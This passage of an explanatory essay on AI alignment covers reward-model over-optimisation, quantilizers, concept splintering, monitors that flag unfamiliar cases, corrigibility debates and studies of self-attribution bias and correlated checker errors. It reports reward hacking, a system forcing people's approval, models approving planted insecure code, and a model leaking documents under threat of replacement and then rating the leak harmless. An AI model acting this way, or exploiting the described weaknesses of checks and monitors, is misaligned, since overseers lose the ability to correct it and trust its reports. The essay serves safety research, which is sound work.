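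In this example, the original system produces a plan with an error above t with probability 1/t³ if errors are heavy-tailed and e^−t if they are light-tailed. A new system behaves exactly like the original, except that with probability 10/t it picks a plan with an error above t. This raises its average score by about 10 or more, however large t is. The table shows how far the new system has strayed from the original, as measured by D.

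| t | How often the new system picks such a plan | D with heavy tails | D with light tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 time in 10 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 time in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 time in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With heavy-tailed errors, by the theorem, the system can raise its average score by any amount while keeping D arbitrarily small, so its behaviour hardly changes. If true value has light tails, its average then stays close to the original system's. With light-tailed errors, the higher score requires a real change in behaviour. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, average true value grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed.

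The system in the last row is no better on average, and it could do harm, because it behaves normally 99,999 times and then does something freakish. A chatbot might produce a page of nonsense, but a system that can act in the world could do something far worse.

The theorem shows that such systems exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training will more likely increase both the score and D. When they examined two open reward models, mostly using random text and text from a chatbot, the scores looked light-tailed. They also used an attack algorithm to search for text with extreme scores. A system that output the best text from this search 1% of the time would have a D of about 13, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02. This suggests that freakish errors were not a practical problem for these models, although the search covered only a tiny part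 of the more than 10^2000 possible texts.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety if they depend on a plan's true value. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, the detector judges very good and very bad plans perfectly but makes errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on mediocre ones. A plan that scores 6 is then about 300,000 times as likely to be mediocre and overrated as to be excellent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains why the true score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

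A detector whose output always lies between 0 and 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors, so limiting the range removes the theorem's main assumption. But this doesn't help if the planner simply picks the highest-scoring plan, because squeezing the scores into a smaller range leaves their order unchanged. Limits can also make a system worse at its task. If the designers of a share-trading system limited how low its score could go, a large loss and a ruinous one would get the same score.

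### Maximising human flourishing

Byrnes worries about what a system that maximises "human flourishing" would do in extreme cases. He imagines a society that can never change and a computer game that replaces people. He also imagines that a frozen detector might end up responding to something unrelated, and that the system might then kill everyone and fill the galaxy with paperclips. Goals that sound more modest can go wrong too. If designers asked a system to minimise expected harm, defined as death or injury, he thinks it would try to lock everyone in underground bunkers with padded walls.

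But Byrnes says it is hard to predict whether maximising flourishing would end in disaster. In 2021, he gave reasons for optimism about a related design, in which a system has many motives and avoids plans on which they conflict. A system that learns the way a brain does may form concepts similar to ours and extend them to new cases much as we would. To kill everybody, the system would also have to grossly misunderstand what people consider acceptable, and such a plan should look bad by nearly any standard it had learned.

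His readers disagreed about how much to worry. One reader thought Goodhart's law takes effect under even the weakest optimisation. He understood the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, by contrast, to think that the effect is milder and that designers can do a lot to correct a system before it becomes disastrous.

The dispute is partly about how large the detector's errors can be. A galaxy of paperclips fits "human flourishing" very badly, so a detector would have to be enormously wrong to score it highest. If errors are never that large, the system will choose a future that at least resembles flourishing. But if they occasionally are, a powerful planner could find one by searching a great many futures. Byrnes's point about human-like concepts gives some reason to expect moderate errors on familiar futures, but less reason to expect them on futures no human has imagined. The experiments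 on reward models can't settle this, since they tested scores for short pieces of text.

### Pass marks and extra detectors

One remedy is to accept any plan whose concept score is above a pass mark, instead of maximising the score. The assistant then has no reason to write fourteen admissions when two are enough. How well this works depends on how the assistant chooses among the letters that pass.

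If the planner chooses at random among the plans that pass, a stricter pass mark can be more dangerous than a lenient one. Suppose again that one letter in 10,000 is bad and outscores every good letter. If 20% of letters pass, one in 2,000 of those is bad. If designers raise the mark so that only one letter in 1,000 passes, one in ten of those is bad, because the higher mark removed only good letters. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if errors in the scores are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as the pass mark rises, the average true value of the plans that pass approaches the average for all plans.

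A lenient pass mark with a random choice among the passing letters is therefore fairly safe, but it gives up most of the benefit of searching. Choosing the passing letter with the largest expected refund restores both the benefit and the danger. If the bad letters also have the largest expected refunds, an assistant that drafts 10,000 letters will again send a bad one 63% of the time.

Designers could also require several detectors to approve each plan. If a second detector misses one bad letter in 10,000 independently of the first, one bad letter in 100 million gets past both, and the risk with 10,000 drafts falls from 63% to 0.01%. If half of the bad letters that get past the first detector also get past the second, the risk falls only to 39%. Byrnes's detectors all read the same world model and learn from the same kind of films, so they would probably make many of the same mistakes. He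 has raised this worry, asking what would happen if the odd cases of 50 different motives all overlapped somewhere, though he was optimistic that it wouldn't be a big problem.

Experiments with language models give some reason to hope that combining detectors would help. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023, states that such combinations "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Each extra detector also requires more computation and wrongly rejects some good plans.

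Labelling new examples during the search addresses the cause more directly. People can label the strange letters the planner has started to favour, and the designers can retrain the detector before the search goes further. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k such rounds would raise the final true score by an amount proportional to ln k, but they did not test this. The method takes human time in every round and conflicts with Byrnes's idea of freezing the detectors. It also works only if the labellers can see what is wrong with the letters.

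### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits search in a more principled way. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in 2016. Instead of taking the best plan, the system ranks the plans that it would ordinarily consider and picks at random from the top fraction q. If an ordinary planner would choose plan x with probability P(x), and no plans tie at the cut-off, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

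Q(x) = P(x)/q if x is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula that also covers ties. Under either formula, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is, so the same limit applies to bad plans as a group, even if the detector ranks them all at the top.

Suppose the assistant drafts 10,000 letters and applies this rule, with the same assumptions about usefulness as before.

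| Rule | Chance of sending a bad letter | Average usefulness of the good letters it may send (standard deviations above an ordinary one) |
|---|---|---|
| Send any letter | 0.01% | 0 |
| Pick from the top 10% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| Pick from the top 1% | 1% | 2.7 |
| Pick from the top 0.1% | 10% | 3.4 |
| Send the best | 63% | 3.9 |

Picking from the top 1% reduces the risk from 63% to 1% but loses about a third of the usefulness. Drafting only 100 letters and sending the best carries the same 1% risk and is almost as useful, with a hundredth of the effort. But the quantilizer's limit on risk stays the same however many letters the assistant drafts, so a faster computer doesn't make it more dangerous.

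The limit's protection depends on how good the ordinary plans are. If the assistant drafts letters the way customers do, and one customer in 20 exaggerates the damage, picking from the top 1% of drafts can make exaggeration up to 100 times as likely. Because 100 times 5% exceeds 100%, the limit allows exaggeration in every letter. If the exaggerated letters score highest, the assistant will exaggerate every time. Quantilizers can protect against harmful acts that people almost never commit, but they protect much less against common ones.

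The risks also add up. An assistant that sends 1,000 letters a day with a 1% risk each will send about ten bad ones a day. If it applies the rule separately to each step of a plan, the limits multiply, so picking from the top 10% at each of three steps can make a harmful sequence up to 1,000 times as likely as it would ordinarily be.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical of methods that make a system optimise less strongly. It argues that they restrict all of the system's planning and acting, good and bad, and does not expect the added safety to justify the lost performance. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system optimises. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) in which language-model agents learned from an overseer's approval of their actions, and training ignored outcomes beyond a short horizon. This prevented the agents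 from learning certain multi-step ways of cheating. However, such a system also doesn't learn good long-term strategies unless the overseer recognises their value in advance.

Limiting the search worsens results more for some tasks than for others. For refund letters, the hundredth-best of 10,000 is probably nearly as good as the best, so the precaution sacrifices little. For designing a better solar cell, perhaps one plan in a million works at all. A planner that picks at random from the top 1% of ordinary plans would then choose a working design about once in 10,000 attempts, and its developers would have a strong incentive to reduce q.

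## What should the system do in cases its examples never covered?

The dental clinic takes bookings only by phone, between eight and nine in the morning, when the woman is teaching. Her assistant could call using a copy of her voice. She has agreed to this, and every fact it gave the receptionist would be true.

The labelled films include people who imitate somebody else's voice on the telephone. Suppose that in all those scenes the listener is wrong about who is speaking, the speaker says something false, the person being imitated hasn't agreed, and somebody loses by it. With voice-copying software, these can occur separately. In the assistant's call, the listener is wrong about who is speaking, but the other three are not true.

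The films can't show how much each feature matters. Suppose a deception detector computes

score = αB + βF + γN + δL, where α + β + γ + δ = 1

and no weight is negative. B is 1 if the listener is wrong about the speaker and 0 if not, and F, N and L do the same for the false statement, the missing consent and the loss. Every filmed impersonation scores 1 and every ordinary call scores 0, whatever the weights are. The assistant's call scores α, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and more films of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

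### How concepts splinter

The formula is based on one by Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem about Alice's poker game. His version is about a machine that sorts red cubes from blue eggs. He calls the problem model splintering.

The primer *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. When that happened, the person also became permanently unresponsive and the brain began to decay, so a doctor could check the heart and infer the rest. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. Franklin and colleagues point out that a police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The usual definition is now brain death, and it will have to change again if anybody learns to repair brains. Franklin and colleagues think that every human concept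 outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features that could stop occurring together, as these did with death.

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman define model splintering as the breakdown of a concept when a system moves from one world model to another, and concept extrapolation as carrying the concept over to the new model. When the concept is a goal or a value, such as honesty in a plan check, they call these value splintering and value extrapolation. The problem can be trivial. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of a new combination of sausage and bread that may or may not be a hot dog.

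More formally, Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}, where F is a set of features, E is the set of situations in which the model is meant to work, and Q gives the probability of some features given others. A refined model covers at least the same situations and predicts them better, often because it has more features. The system then has to express its old score in terms of the new features, and any version that matches the old score in the old situations is acceptable. The score has splintered if two natural versions give different results for a new situation. For example, learning that callers sometimes have colds gives the system a new feature but leaves its concept of deception intact, while learning about copied voices splinters the concept.

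The definition of "natural" has to exclude versions that match the old score everywhere except on one particular telephone call. Armstrong admits that his definition is full of caveats. One of his readers added that an exception is sometimes right. If the factory's manager keeps one cube and one egg in a display case for visitors, the machine should leave them there, even though no simple extension of its sorting rule would include that exception.

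Armstrong advises designers against looking for a perfect theory of value first, since people manage by moving from one imperfect model to the next. Nobody needs to settle the ethics of creating a race of willing slaves, for example, if nobody creates one. But he doesn't think moving between models is easy. He asks what would have happened if Homer had programmed an AI to increase people's honour, a word that has since covered reputation, chastity, vengeance and personal integrity. He expects the concept of happiness to divide next. He thinks there is no answer to discover about whether a being with no continuous sense of identity could be happy, so people will have to choose one. Some choices would still be clearly worse than others, such as counting a statue of a happy person as happy.

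His collection of posts, also called *Concept Extrapolation*, argues that training data is never sufficient, so a system must extrapolate its key concepts better than people can.

### Noticing an unfamiliar case

Byrnes says the system first has to detect when its concepts no longer fit the case, and then decide what to do. He is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitoring program could detect this, even if it couldn't identify what the system's strange thought was about. He suggests four signs it could use.

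| Sign | How it might appear when the assistant considers the call |
|---|---|
| A detector's estimate is very uncertain | Honesty could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Detectors disagree in a new way | Helpfulness and "nobody gets hurt" are high, but honesty is low |
| The plan seems better, then worse, as attention shifts | It looks good in view of the woman's consent and bad in view of the receptionist's mistake |
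| The world model finds the situation improbable | The woman's voice is on the telephone and in a classroom at the same time |

In a comment to Armstrong, Byrnes compared such signs to human feelings. People tend to feel surprised when they have to revise their picture of the world, and torn when their values have splintered. Most employers would want a human assistant to check with them at such moments, and he found this a compelling reason to make a machine do the same.

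Designers can already look for the first sign by training several detectors on the same labels and comparing their scores. If the detectors have settled on different values of α, they will score the assistant's call differently. But they may all settle on the same value, because training favours simple cues. If ten networks had trained on the tank photographs, all ten might have learned to recognise the weather, and they would have given the same answer for every new picture. Franklin and colleagues cite a medical system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. It would have classed a patient who hadn't yet had treatment as healthy, and nothing would have flagged the error.

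Another of Armstrong's readers thought he was treating two problems as one. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs will have trouble with a white cat, even though it has learned no new features and its model hasn't changed. A monitor that checked only for changes in the model would miss this. The reader also warned that measures of uncertainty prevent many kinds of failure but will never detect every dangerous case in advance. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree, and that he was more interested in how a system could handle such cases on its own.

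### Rejecting the plan

The simplest response is to be conservative and treat a plan as bad whenever the monitor detects an unfamiliar case, then look for another plan. The assistant would give up on the copied voice and perhaps write to the clinic instead. Armstrong recommends something similar, in which the system becomes more cautious as the goal splinters further. He thinks this improves on methods such as quantilizers, whose settings don't indicate when a system needs to be careful.

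A conservative system may find something unfamiliar in every plan and therefore do nothing. Byrnes doesn't regard this as dangerous unless the system is in charge of something that needs urgent action, such as a burning aeroplane. He thinks it would be acceptable for early AGIs to freeze sometimes, since they could still do useful work such as inventing technology and designing safer successors.

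That may be too hopeful, because new technologies tend to splinter concepts, leaving it unclear how they apply. Byrnes makes this point when discussing plans that take the world far from anything in the examples. A system that rejected unfamiliar plans could do routine work such as filling in forms, but it might also reject any useful invention.

He is more worried about what developers would do with a system that always froze. They would turn its caution down until it did useful work, and nobody knows whether the remaining caution would be enough. In 2021 he argued that AGIs will inevitably have several such settings, which trade safety against capability. Developers have some reason to be cautious because they want to keep their systems under control, but he doubted that this would be enough in a competitive market and hoped that AI policy specialists would find a way to coordinate them.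 He would not consider conservatism practical if it removed nearly all of a system's ability for a slight gain in safety, but he didn't know whether it would.

### Stopping to ask

Byrnes would prefer a system that stays cautious but can reduce its uncertainty. In one version, whenever the system meets an unfamiliar case, the monitor shuts it down and prints out its network activity. The programmers then work out what thought the activity represented and tell the system how good or bad that thought was.

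He calls this story unrealistic. An image classifier can show people the picture that confused it, but an AGI's thought might be billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Until 2024, his main stated reason for doubt was the lack of good enough interpretability tools. His 2026 revision adds that people would be too few and too slow. If one system has 100,000 thoughts a day, the monitor stops 1% of them, and each stopped thought takes ten minutes to judge, the work would occupy about 21 people working eight-hour days.

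The problem is much easier when the planner writes its options in words. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues gave robots a way to ask for help just often enough to keep errors below a chosen rate.

1. A language model lists several possible next steps, and the system adds the option "none of these". If someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the list might include both.
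2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. Beforehand, the designers ran the model on a set of calibration cases for which people had supplied the right answers. They recorded the probability that the model gave to the right answer each time.
4. They use those probabilities to set a threshold. With 99 calibration cases and a target error rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of the 99 probabilities.
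5. In a new case, the robot keeps every option at or above the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Statisticians call this conformal prediction. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the right answers are ranked by probability. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the lowest five and falling below the threshold. This holds even for a poor language model, which gives right answers low probabilities. That lowers the threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks more questions.

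In tests on simulated and real robots, the method came close to the chosen success rate and generally needed less help than the simpler methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. Later work has tried to reduce needless questions. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac first have the language model use stored examples to reason about whether an instruction is ambiguous. They then apply the same kind of calibration.

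The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, and they no longer do when a concept splinters. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 calls involve copied voices, and that the assistant is confidently wrong about all 10 and so never asks. If it also makes 40 mistakes on the other 990 calls, its error rate is the guaranteed 5%. A few years later, 300 of every 1,000 calls involve copied voices. If the threshold and the error rate for each kind of call stay the same, the assistant now makes about 328 mistakes per 1,000 calls. The designers could calibrate it again, but only after people had decided the right answers for copied voices.

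The guarantee also assumes that the person who answers is right. Armstrong distinguishes wishes that people have but haven't fully expressed from wishes that aren't yet definite. A question can settle the first kind. But if the woman has never thought about whether a copied voice would deceive the receptionist, her answer may depend on how the assistant asks. Armstrong argues that the system then needs another way to resolve the ambiguity.

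Sometimes people don't know what to ask. John Wentworth gives the example of an inventor who designs a cheap fusion generator for his garage and never wonders whether somebody could turn it into a bomb. His values are clear enough, but he has overlooked a fact. Wentworth concludes that a system able to design machines beyond human understanding needs an equally superhuman ability to notice what might be wrong with them. Byrnes thought ordinary precautions would help, such as training inventors to look for unintended uses. He also thought no AI would notice everything either.

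### A system that wants to ask

Byrnes's third option is to make the machine want to get things right, as a good human assistant does, so that it asks when unsure without needing a monitor to make it. It could then use all its intelligence to recognise doubtful cases, explain its thoughts in words people understand, and learn when they like to be interrupted.

But the system also learns its wish to ask from examples, and those examples may not cover every case. Byrnes asks what would happen if the supervisor were drunk, confused or dead, or if the system asked a leading question. The assistant might ask the woman, "Shall I save you the trouble of ringing?" and take her yes as consent to the copied voice. The monitor was supposed to protect people if the system's motives were wrong, but people lose that protection if the system asks only because it wants to.

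Whether this matters depends on who is right in an old dispute. Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that if a system wants to help people but has a slightly wrong idea of what helping means, it will tend to correct that idea, because the people it serves would want it to. He described "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes", meaning that a system that starts with roughly the right motives will move towards better ones, so its designers don't need to get them exactly right.

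Byrnes replied in 2020 that some mistakes affect the process that should correct them. His examples were errors in the system's idea of what it means for a person to want something, in its understanding of the norms of human communication, and in its inclination to examine itself. A system with a wrong idea of wanting will misread the feedback that should correct it. Suppose that each round of reflection halves an ordinary mistake but enlarges a mistake about wanting by 5%. After ten rounds, the ordinary mistake has shrunk to about 0.1% of its original size. After fifty rounds, the mistake about wanting is more than eleven times as large as it was. Christiano's picture holds only if reflection shrinks every kind of mistake.

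Eliezer Yudkowsky is more pessimistic, for a different reason. He expects any powerful AGI to care about what happens in the future, and thinks this is incompatible with accepting correction, since a corrected system might no longer bring about the future it wanted. But Christiano intended his proposal to last only until "all contemporary thinking about AI has been thoroughly obsoleted", by which time AI systems might have helped to find something better.

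Byrnes doesn't accept Yudkowsky's argument either. He replied in 2021 that a system can care both about the future and about other things, such as being helpful, and that it might not want to change this mixture on reflection. Caring about the future would make it capable, and caring about the other things would let people correct it. But he later worried, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, that desires about outcomes will eventually override desires about conduct, which gives Yudkowsky's side some support.

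Byrnes leans towards pessimism, slightly more than he used to. In 2024 he was "not convinced" that a system would correct the sensitive mistakes, and by January 2026 he didn't think it would. Nobody has tested either position on a system powerful enough to matter. For checking plans, Byrnes's reply to Christiano seems the stronger argument, because honesty and asking for permission both depend on the norms of communication, one of the three areas where he expects mistakes to persist.

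### When learning continues

So far, the world has changed while the concept stayed the same. If the system keeps learning, the concept can change too, even if the designers freeze the detector.

Suppose the detector measures activity along one direction in the system's internal state that represented deception when the designers froze the detector. As the world model learns, it rotates its representations by one degree a week, so surprise gradually moves toward the direction that deception used to occupy. After a year, the unchanged detector responds more to surprise, with a weight of sin 52° (0.79), than to deception, with a weight of cos 52° (0.62).

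The designers could catch this by showing the system the old labelled films every week and checking the scores. They could also use the films to adjust the detector, as Byrnes has suggested. The films still wouldn't provide any information about copied voices. Franklin and colleagues consider it essential to retrain a system on new data while it is in use, which means people have to keep supplying labels.

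There is an argument that the detector can't, in general, label the new cases it is sure of, learn from those labels and move on to harder ones, though this would save a lot of work. If each round safely settled at least one more case, enough rounds would settle all of them, including questions people haven't settled. The detector would then have produced human judgments that didn't come from people, so at some point it must either go wrong or take in new information from them.

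Deliberate changes are less worrying than gradual ones, because the system would judge a plan to change its values by the values it already has, like the parent who avoids nihilist philosophy. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes therefore doesn't expect a system that values human flourishing to persuade itself that "human flourishing" is another term for hydrogen. A reader remarked that people fail to protect their values in this way all the time. Gradual drift also doesn't require a plan. Each small change to the world model improves its predictions, and the system never decides whether to let its idea of deception change.

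Designers could instead keep correcting the system's motives with a reward, but Byrnes thinks this leads to the opposite failure. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes learning as a process that sculpts a system's motives to predict future reward more and more accurately. Eventually the motives fit the reward too closely, and the system starts to exploit mistakes in it. For example, if the reward includes human approval, the system may find ways to force people to approve.

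If the designers stop the sculpting early, the system may meet a new idea that its motives don't cover. Byrnes thinks a person in that position would keep thinking and consulting her social instincts until she had a view. A machine without such instincts might form a preference roughly at random, or dislike every option and do nothing until a competitor overtook it. One reader doubted that the difference was so large, since models like Claude Opus can already reason in detail about unfamiliar questions. That reply is reasonable for language models, which have learned from a lot of human reasoning about new cases, but it applies less to the kind of system Byrnes has in mind. Another reader pointed out that a design can suffer from both failures at once, so finding a middle setting may not be enough.

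Byrnes now places his two main approaches on the same spectrum. The plan to build in social instincts does much more sculpting than the plan to plant a concept, which does little after the concept is in place. In *My AGI safety research*, he writes that he suspects "the whole spectrum stinks". At the end of 2025, he was still confused about continued learning and wasn't sure he stood by everything he had published on it that year.

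Human experience supports both sides. People call some changes in a person's values brainwashing and others wisdom. A radical teenager may ask his friends to shoot him if he ever turns conservative. Years later he may be glad they didn't, but he is judging by his changed values, so his approval can't show that the change was for the better. Designers would face the same difficulty if they asked an assistant, after five years of learning, whether its idea of honesty had improved.

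## Can a system be trusted to judge its own plans?

The assistant has drafted a letter falsely telling the shop that the coffee machine arrived broken. Its designers want it to rate the letter's honesty before sending it. They can ask in the conversation where it wrote the letter, or they can paste the letter and the facts into a new conversation and ask there. The model and the letter are the same either way, so the ratings should match.

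*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own, a tendency called self-attribution bias. The researchers tested about ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and changed only where the action appeared. In the neutral version, it was part of a user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, the model rated the action in the same response that contained it, or in its next response.

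The main tests used four tasks:

- The model repaired a fault in a real program and rated whether the repair was correct. Running the program's tests then showed whether it was.
- The model repaired a program in which the researchers had planted comments asking for insecure code. They kept only the repairs that followed those comments, then asked the model to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the repair.
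- The model handled a company's email under threat of replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.
- The model rated fixed actions in 200 written scenarios, about half of which involved scam emails.

When GPT-5 rated its own repairs in a new conversation, it scored a working repair above a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the repair appeared as GPT-5's own previous message, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the repair in one response. The bias raised its ratings of faulty repairs, which the check is meant to catch, more than its ratings of working ones. In one of the tests with insecure code, the bias made approval five times as likely. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking it. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

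### Why a model favours what it has just written

The bias was strongest when a model rated something it had just produced. Telling a model "you wrote this" in a new conversation hardly changed its ratings. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whoever the prompt named as the author. The layout of the conversation doesn't fully explain the bias either. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's repairs in the same layout, as if they were its own, and still ranked them correctly 99% of the time.

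Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognise their own answers, and that producing an answer works like a commitment to it. Developers also train models to behave like coherent agents, and it would be incoherent for a model to leak a document and then call the leak reckless. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't establish either. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

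The bias didn't appear for every model in every task, and it was weaker for essays and multiple-choice questions. The tasks were also short, so the size of the bias over a long piece of work is unknown. Byrnes's detectors might avoid it because, unlike a language-model agent that reviews its own plans, they read the world model directly and have no conversation to stay consistent with.

Designers can remove much of the bias by copying the plan into a new conversation, though they may be tempted to continue the old one because that takes less computation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) also argues for separate review sessions, and found no evidence that a second review in the original session helps. Of the problems reported, 26.2% were real with one review and 21.0% with two, apparently because the second review added complaints instead of reconsidering the first review.

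### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A check at least makes a model consider whether its plan is acceptable. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro plan when nothing in the instructions raises that question. Each model received a first-person picture of a simulated scene, an ordinary goal and a list of possible actions, and returned a sequence of actions. It could reach every goal either by following a norm or by breaking one. For example, it could cross a road at the crosswalk or walk straight over. The picture showed the facts that made the norm relevant, but the instructions didn't mention it.

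The 550 scenes covered eleven tasks, including queuing, returning shared objects and keeping out of private rooms. Each planner attempted every scene once with no hint, once with a broad category such as "traffic rules", and once with the rule itself.

| Hint | Norm followed (%) | Norm followed and goal reached (%) | Failed by not recognising the norm (%) | Failed by sacrificing the norm or the goal (%) |
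|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.3 | 47.3 | 6.8 |
| Broad category | 43.9 | 34.5 | 32.8 | 18.0 |
| The rule | 63.8 | 50.6 | 12.5 | 21.9 |

Without a hint, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, and in nearly half of all trials they reached it by breaking the norm. Hints that named only a broad category, such as "traffic rules", raised compliance by 19 percentage points, even though such a category adds no information about crosswalks. The planners had evidently learned many norms that they didn't apply without a hint.

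Further tests with Gemini 3 Pro help explain why. When people described the relevant facts of the scene in words, without stating a rule, its compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%. Stating the rule raised it only slightly further, to 70.4%. Giving Gemini five general norms retrieved from a large collection raised compliance only to 24.5%. Its main difficulty was therefore noticing which facts in the picture mattered. The descriptions may have helped partly because people had already selected those facts. A small model trained to select them automatically raised compliance to 50.2%. This suggests designers of a plan check would gain more by having the system list the relevant facts than by giving it more rules.

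Even when the planners had the rule, they broke it in over a third of trials. Some of these failures may reflect the benchmark more than the planners. Without a hint, they never washed a used dish or returned a shared object, but people would disagree about how much that matters, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their norms aren't universal. Few people, though, would defend entering private rooms, which the planners avoided in only 0.7% of trials without a hint, compared with 71.3% when they had the rule.

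Asking a model directly whether a plan breaks a norm should help more than giving it a vague hint. *NormAct* didn't test this, because its planners never judged a finished plan. A checker that uses the same model and picture as the planner may also miss what the planner missed, such as a sign on a door.

### Can a language model verify a plan?

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as in sudoku. Some researchers therefore expected language models to improve their answers by checking them. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 on puzzles whose answers a program can verify. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate query, and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, a reliable program judged GPT-4's solutions instead and reported the first error.

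| Puzzle | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved with GPT-4 checking (%) | Solved with a program checking (%) | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted (%) | Right answers GPT-4 rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers | 5 | 3 | 38 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Colouring a network so that neighbours differ | 16 | 2 | 37 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Rearranging blocks | 40 | 55 | 87 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Rearranging blocks, with misleading names | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 97.1 |

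Self-checking made GPT-4 worse at three of the four puzzles, mainly because it rejected right answers. Its mistakes with the blocks are more worrying for a plan check, because it accepted nearly a fifth of the wrong plans. The program's feedback mattered little, since GPT-4 did about as well when it answered the same question up to 25 times and the program picked out a right answer.

Later models did much better with detailed instructions. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, used models from October 2024. They told Gemini 1.5 Pro to take each action in turn, look up the conditions it required, check that they were met, and write down the resulting situation. With a majority vote over five checks, the model's success rate at rearranging blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. When a reliable program did the checking instead,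 the rate was 91.5%.

Most of the improvement came from the procedure. On a harder set of block puzzles, Gemini's success rate rose from 55.7% to 79.5% when the prompt included the rules and the procedure. With only an instruction to evaluate the plan carefully, the rate rose from 56.1% to 57.5%. The most common remaining mistake was accepting a wrong plan.

Unlike a block puzzle, a refund letter doesn't come with a complete list of conditions, such as that the hand must be empty before it picks up a block. The assistant could still compare each claim in its letter with the order and the delivery record. That would probably catch "it arrived broken", but it might not catch the sentence about the puddle, which is true but misleading.

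More recent results cover related tasks. GPT-5's 99% score on its own repairs shows that a 2025 model could judge its own code well in a new conversation. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs to check agents' work, and GPT-6 Astra did best. The models' programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs blocked every attack but accepted only 23% of valid solutions. Checks that strict would let the assistant send very few letters. The models weren't judging their own plans, so these results don't show whether they would be as strict with those.

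Stronger models may not be better at judging their own plans. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. As models became stronger, they became less useful for checking their own answers but more useful for checking answers from other model families. This makes sense if most of the mistakes a strong model still makes are ones it would also judge correct.

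### Mistakes that the planner and the checker share

Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 plans the assistant makes are bad. An independent checker that misses 5% of the bad plans lets 10 through. If the checker shares the planner's mistakes and misses 60%, it lets 120 through. Designers might not notice this problem if they test the checker on other planners' plans, because it could still miss only 5% of the bad ones there.

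One way for the miss rate to reach 60% is for the checker to miss every mistake that it shares with the planner and 5% of the rest. If *s* is the fraction of bad plans that come from shared mistakes, then

s + 0.05 × (1 − s) = 0.6

and s is about 0.58. The table shows what would happen if the designers changed the checker.

| Checker | Bad plans that pass, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Shares no mistakes with the planner | 10 |
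| Shares 58% of them | 120 |
| Shares 58% of them and takes a majority vote of three answers | 116 |
| Is a different model and shares 20% of them | 48 |

Voting hardly helps because it removes only random errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Each model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around their average, so averaging them removed the variation. But different models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction. Their errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after adjusting for extreme values.

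Larger models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas picking a wrong option at random would give 33%. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

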